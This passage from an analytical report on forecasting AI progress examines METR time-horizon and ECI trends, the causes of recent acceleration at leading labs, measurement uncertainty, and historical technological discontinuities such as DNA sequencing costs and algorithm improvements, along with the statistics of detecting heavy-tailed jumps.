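| Frontier's yearly gain | – | 7 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

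B's rate more than doubles after year 2, but the frontier's rate doesn't change until year 5, and then only slightly. A forecaster who extrapolates the frontier would be right about the two developers combined for the next few years, but one who extrapolates B's past would be badly wrong about B.

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration matters more for the future. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential evidence that METR examined at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. If so, better models should speed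 up research further. But nostalgebraist suspects that the cause was Anthropic scaling up reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, which would have raised its rate of progress only once, as it had for OpenAI.

Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's trend after the break is 29 points a year. If the earlier rate was half that, dprkay's version gives about 24 points a year, and the two forecasts differ by 11 points after two years.

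Recent ECI results put the leading developers close together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 to Astra's 169, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. At 14 points a year, that gap is about two and a half months of progress. In November, Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it.

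That tie complicates nostalgebraist's account. If OpenAI had sped up only once, in 2024, and Anthropic had been improving faster since late 2025, Anthropic should have pulled ahead. OpenAI seems to have sped up again, perhaps because it returned to large pretraining runs. Each company has too few scores to establish this, and such changes will remain hard to see in the frontier trend as long as the developers take turns in the lead.

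### Unequal steps along the time scale

These comparisons all treat a tenfold increase in the horizon as the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

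The correction affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes most, and for some of them the corrected horizon lies outside METR's original 95% interval. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of the models' ability directly, without converting them into minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. METR's trend line therefore seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where its values in minutes are wrong.

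This is only partly reassuring for a forecaster, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks. Another flat stretch between, say, 50 and 500 hours would make the horizon rise sharply with little improvement in the models, and a steep stretch would make it stall. Either could look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

Long tasks may also be easier to divide than short ones. Cotra notes that one person usually has to do a one-hour debugging job from start to finish, while a team can split a month-long project into smaller pieces. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of almost any size. She doubts that this will work completely, since dividing up a project well is itself a long task. But to the extent that it does, the horizon would stop being a useful measure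 soon after it passed a few weeks.

### Uncertain human times and too few long tasks

METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for each. The times for the other tasks come from only a few people each. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

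The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the whole line moves up or down without changing slope. But the date of any milestone still shifts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent rate and eight at the old one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope by making those tasks appear too short compared with the easier ones.

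The shortage of long tasks makes the horizons of recent models harder to estimate. When METR tested Opus 4.6, it had only 19 tasks of more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. Running a model more often on the same tasks doesn't narrow the interval much, because the runs tend to have the same outcome. The runs all succeeded or all failed on 83% of the tasks, whereas Nguyen and Fithian would expect this on about 60% if the runs were independent.

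Forecasts then magnify these errors. Suppose a forecaster draws a line through two measurements T years apart and extends it τ years past the later one. An error of s in the later measurement moves both the starting point and the slope, so it changes the forecast by

s × (1 + τ/T)

Opus 4.6's interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.64 in natural logarithms. If the earlier measurement is exact and one year older, this uncertainty alone gives a one-year forecast an error of 1.28, or a factor of 3.6. If the earlier measurement is six years older, the error is 0.75, or a factor of 2.1.

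After a trend breaks, forecasters want to use only the newer data, but a short record makes their forecasts much more sensitive to noise in the latest result. Old data made METR's seven-month forecast less accurate, and a noisy new point seems to have done the same to Cotra's March revision.

### The gap between test tasks and real work

A forecaster may care less about METR's tasks than about AI's usefulness at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

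A constant ratio of 33 would only delay the dates by about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the inferred one from June to October 2026, so the delay would be getting longer. Four months is a short period on which to base that conclusion. The comparison also relies on converting ECI into hours, which is an extrapolation for the newest models, so some of the growing gap could come from the conversion.

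Other tests support Naam's claim that a gap exists, though they don't measure its size. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee.

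## Sudden jumps: how common they are and whether they are increasing

Simple trend forecasts missed both the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and OpenAI's pretraining acceleration in 2026. To judge whether such surprises are unusual, we need to know how often other technologies jump. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in the cost histories they studied, but jumps in the best available product can be lost in average costs. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, searched for jumps directly.

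### Measuring jumps in years of progress

According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed suddenly. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They found enough data to study 38 trends.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it was. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now reaches 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend. The researchers counted a jump of more than ten years as a discontinuity and one of at least a hundred years as a large discontinuity. They called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure surprising.

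Progress that only catches up after a pause doesn't count as a jump, because the method subtracts the years that have passed. If OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026 because two years of delayed work arrived at once, much of that fall would not count.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, reports 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of them:

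- the Pyramid of Djoser (structure height)
- the SS Great Eastern (ship size)
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (message speed)
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War (altitude)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight (travel speed)
- the George Washington Bridge (span length)
- nuclear weapons (explosive power per unit of weight)
- the first intercontinental missile (speed of delivering a weapon)
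- a superconductor discovered in 1987 (operating temperature)

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. These jumps accounted for 14% of total progress in an average trend, so even in this collection most progress came in other ways.

### What the large jumps had in common

Several jumps happened when a technology that had been improving for years became usable for a new purpose. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the jump in the transatlantic speed record this way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as the ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes improved in speed and range over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until range reached about 1,600 miles. The record then rose fourfold.

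The transatlantic record jumped because a bottleneck disappeared. Forecasters could have seen the jump coming by tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes separately, but not by tracking the record alone. Grace makes the same point about missiles.

Other jumps involved features that few people were trying to maximise. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A jump in one feature can have little effect on overall value. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

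Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters should expect faster progress after a jump.

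Grace also asks whether trends become smoother when they depend on more parts. She finds this idea intuitive, but notes that the eight trends in basic physics, which should depend on few parts, were not especially jumpy. The study therefore does not clearly support the idea.

### How selection affects the rate

We can infer little about technologies in general from the 32% figure, because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that people suggest half of those for study but only 2% of the rest. The researchers would then study 10 trends with a jump and about 20 without, so they would find jumps in a third of their sample, although the true share is 2%. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound.

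Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each one and judged that 12 (24%) had a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the 50. A commenter familiar with the AI Impacts study noted that it had covered seven of the technologies Sempere considered big jumps and confirmed three, so his guess is plausible. But Wikipedia's editors may favour technologies with dramatic histories, and Sempere admits that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many.

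Measuring jumps in years also makes them much harder to find in fast-moving fields. Ten years of progress is a 10% increase for a quantity that grows 1% a year, but a 59,000-fold increase for one that triples every year. Another commenter on Sempere's post considered a secret AI project costing $1 trillion, about 10,000 times as much as the largest projects of the time. Such a project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in training compute.

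AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, either in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012. This is weak evidence that AI progresses smoothly, because AI improves so fast that even a large jump can fall short of ten years' progress. The image-recognition trend was also based on only two years of earlier results. Farmer and Lafond divide each forecast error by the trend's volatility, which gives a fairer comparison between fast and slow technologies.

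### DNA sequencing after 2007

DNA sequencing shows that a technology can depart far from its trend without a ten-year jump at any single data point. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) lists the cost of sequencing a human genome at centres funded by America's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The cost fell from $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, or about 35% a year. The table extends that rate from October 2007.

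| | Actual cost | Old trend | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | $3.1 million | $6.4 million | 2.1× |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | $4.7 million | 14× |
| October 2009 | $70,000 | $3.1 million | 43× |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | $1.3 million | 168× |
| May 2022 | $562 | $14,000 | 26× |

The component that changed was the sequencing machine. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, the method used for the Human Genome Project, and that later figures are for "second-generation" machines. Most of the new machines read DNA in pieces of 75 to 150 bases (the letters of the genetic code), compared with 500 to 600 for the old ones. Shorter pieces are harder to assemble, so NHGRI assumed that most new machines had to read each part of the genome 30 times instead of six. The cost is

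cost per genome = cost per base × bases in the genome × number of times each is read

The last factor became five times worse, yet the cost per genome fell 920-fold in four years. So the cost per base must have fallen up to 4,600-fold.

Before 2008, the yearly fall in sequencing cost averaged 0.43 in natural logarithms, with a volatility of 0.18. In the year to October 2008, the fall was 3.04. A one-year forecast based on the six past changes would have missed this by about 13 times the typical error given by Farmer and Lafond's formula. Their Student t distribution, which allows for the short record, implies an error that large only about once in 25,000 forecasts. The jump barely affects their pooled results because so few of the forecasts were for sequencing.

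The drop in the cost of sequencing a genome was both a jump and a temporary change in the trend. Costs fell 21-fold in the first year and kept falling quickly for three more, averaging a 5.5-fold drop per year over the four years. They then fell by only about 22% a year until 2022, more slowly than before 2008. A forecaster in October 2011 who extended the fast trend would have predicted that a genome would cost about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022. A forecaster who applied the pre-2008 rate to the new, lower cost would have predicted $86, which was too low by a factor of 6.6 but far closer than the first forecast.

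By AI Impacts' measure, the change in the first quarter of 2008 put the cost less than two years ahead of the old trend, and the change over the whole first year put it about six years ahead. Neither would count as a discontinuity. By October 2011 the cost was 12 years ahead, but it got there in many smaller steps.

The funders of sequencing research partly expected the fall in cost. In 2004, when a genome cost about $10 million to sequence, NHGRI began funding new machines with the goal of reaching $100,000 in five years. The cost in October 2009 was $70,000. Extending the trend from 2001 to 2004 would have given $1.3 million, 18 times too high. Knowing about the programme would have helped a forecaster, although official targets can also be badly wrong, as those in the processor roadmap were.

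The jump was also smaller for people who needed more than raw sequence. Sboner (2011) divides the cost of a sequencing project into stages, including collecting samples, sequencing, managing the data and analysing the results. If sequencing was 80% of the total and the other costs stayed the same, a 920-fold fall in the sequencing cost would make the project only five times cheaper.

### Most algorithms barely improve, and a few improve enormously

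Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied 113 families of algorithms, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is all the algorithms that find exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path between two points. They compared algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. For a problem of size one million, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs a trillion steps, while one that takes n steps needs a million.

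Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because researchers replaced an algorithm whose steps grew exponentially with one whose steps grew much more slowly. Sherry and Thompson compared these rates with the improvement in processor performance from 1978 to 2017:

| Problem size | Median family's yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
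|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Progress within an algorithm family came in large, rare steps. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. For example, one improvement in finding the part of a list with the largest sum gave a millionfold gain for a list of a million numbers. A forecaster would have seen all of that gain arrive in a single year, even though it averages out to 41% a year over 40 years, much like progress in hardware.

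These results suggest that gains are heavy-tailed in two senses. Some algorithm families improve far more than others, so a forecaster who studies one algorithm learns little about the rest. Within a family, a long period without improvement is also poor evidence that a large gain is unlikely. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families then known, so someone who watched a typical family that decade would have seen no improvement.

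Progress in AI is probably smoother than Sherry and Thompson's results suggest, for three reasons. They counted only improvements that change how steps grow with problem size. This leaves out small gains from better engineering and makes progress look more abrupt than it is for users. They also excluded approximate algorithms, which account for most of neural network training. Finally, a breakthrough in one algorithm helps only with its share of the work. If an operation takes 10% of the computing in a training run, a better algorithm for it can save at most 10%.

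Still, AI has had at least one dominant improvement, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The idea came from a single paper in 2017, but its value grew with the size of training runs, so the benefits appeared over years as developers scaled up.

### Are large surprises becoming more common in AI?

Record ECI scores are a good place to look for sudden jumps. The table uses the scores Epoch AI published for models released up to June 2026.

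| | Models that set a record | Total rise | Average step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 16.5 | 2.7 | 6.6 (o1-mini) |
| 2025 | 7 | 12.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| 1 January to 9 June 2026 | 4 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |

The two largest jumps came with o1-mini and o1 in late 2024, and both resulted from the introduction of reasoning. Extending the line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a score of 130.7 for September 2024. That month, o1-mini scored 136.6, which was 5.9 points above the trend, or about two years ahead of it.

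Claude Fable 5.2 beat the trend by a similar number of points. It scored 174 in November 2026, while Epoch AI's trend, fitted to records up to June, gives about 168 for that date. But the trend rises 14 points a year, so a score six points above it is only about five months early. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that day ran from 164.4 to 173.9, so a record this high had about a one-in-twenty chance. Bogaart and colleagues stress that it is a single data point, although GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it.

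Some of the gap may come from changes in scoring. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model a score of 166, but by November Epoch AI's score for it was 169. That three-point revision is larger than most steps between records, so a forecaster who compares a new score with an old trend line can see a jump that is partly due to the change in scoring.

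Faster average progress can also look like more frequent jumps. A gain of seven points in six months would have been four points above the trend when the frontier was rising six points a year, but it is exactly on trend at 14 points a year. Anyone who counts gains above a fixed size will find more of them after the trend steepens, even if forecasts that use the new trend are as accurate as earlier forecasts were.

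More frequent releases create more chances for a surprise, but they also break the same progress into smaller steps. If 1% of releases are far above the trend, the chance of at least one in a year is 7% with seven releases and 26% with 30. Ho and colleagues estimate that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 above o3-pro, released two months earlier, so people who had used the models in between had already seen most of the gain.

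Someone who follows more benchmarks is also more likely to see an extreme result. If each benchmark has a 1% chance a year of producing one, someone who follows ten has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one that year, and someone who follows a hundred has a 63% chance, provided the results are independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) shows that the major benchmarks pass 90% at different times, after which they barely distinguish between leading models. Developers of new benchmarks choose harder tasks, often ones on which scores start near zero. Scores then tend to rise quickly in the middle of the range, which can look like a jump even if the underlying ability improves steadily.

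A reader of Sempere's post made the related objection that a technology can follow a smooth line on a specialist's graph and still shock everyone else. This is a fair point about preparing for AI's effects, since most people don't follow ECI. But this kind of surprise comes from not watching the trend, so better publicity could reduce it without any change in how AI progresses.

Over longer periods, jumps in technology generally show no clear sign of becoming more frequent. Most of the discontinuities AI Impacts found came after 1800, when records improved. Of the nine robust events since 1900, seven happened by 1960. This doesn't show a decline either, because a constant rate from 1900 to 2020 would put seven or more of the nine in the first half about 9% of the time.

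### How much data it would take

Even ideal data would need a long time to show whether AI's errors have heavy tails. Suppose a forecaster has 30 independent errors and knows the true standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, an error beyond three standard deviations has a probability of 0.27%. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is 1.4%. The chance of seeing at least one in 30 observations is

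1 − (1 − 0.0027)³⁰ = 8% if errors are normal

1 − (1 − 0.0138)³⁰ = 34% if they follow the Student distribution

In the heavy-tailed case, the forecaster has a 66% chance of seeing no extreme error. If the two distributions seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing no extreme error lowers the probability of heavy tails only from 50% to 42%, while seeing one or more raises it to 81%.

With 300 observations, the forecaster could treat three or more extreme errors as a sign of heavy tails. This rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time and detects real heavy tails 79% of the time. With 500 observations and a threshold of four, the detection rate rises to 92%. A test that uses the whole shape of the distribution could work with roughly 100 observations. At the early 2026 pace of about nine ECI records a year, collecting 100 observations would take 11 years and collecting 300 would take 33.

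In practice, the forecaster must also estimate the standard deviation from the same data, and an extreme value inflates that estimate. In a sample of n values, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the average. For ten values the limit is 2.85, so a three-standard-deviation outlier is impossible, however extreme the value. For the 13 reasoning models in Epoch AI's trend, the limit would be 3.3 if deviations were measured from a simple average.

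Showing that jumps have become more common is harder still, because it requires enough of them in two separate periods. Suppose the rate of jumps doubles between two periods of equal length. A forecaster would need about 54 jumps, 18 in the first period and 36 in the second, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm. AI Impacts found only ten large robust events in more than 4,000 years.

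Pooling many benchmarks adds less information than the number of results suggests, because the results are far from independent. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast AI milestones in which many of the repeated observations depended on a few sources. Changes in benchmark versions and test procedures also made some scores hard to compare. If one new model sets records on twenty benchmarks in the same week, the twenty results may provide little more information than a single observation.
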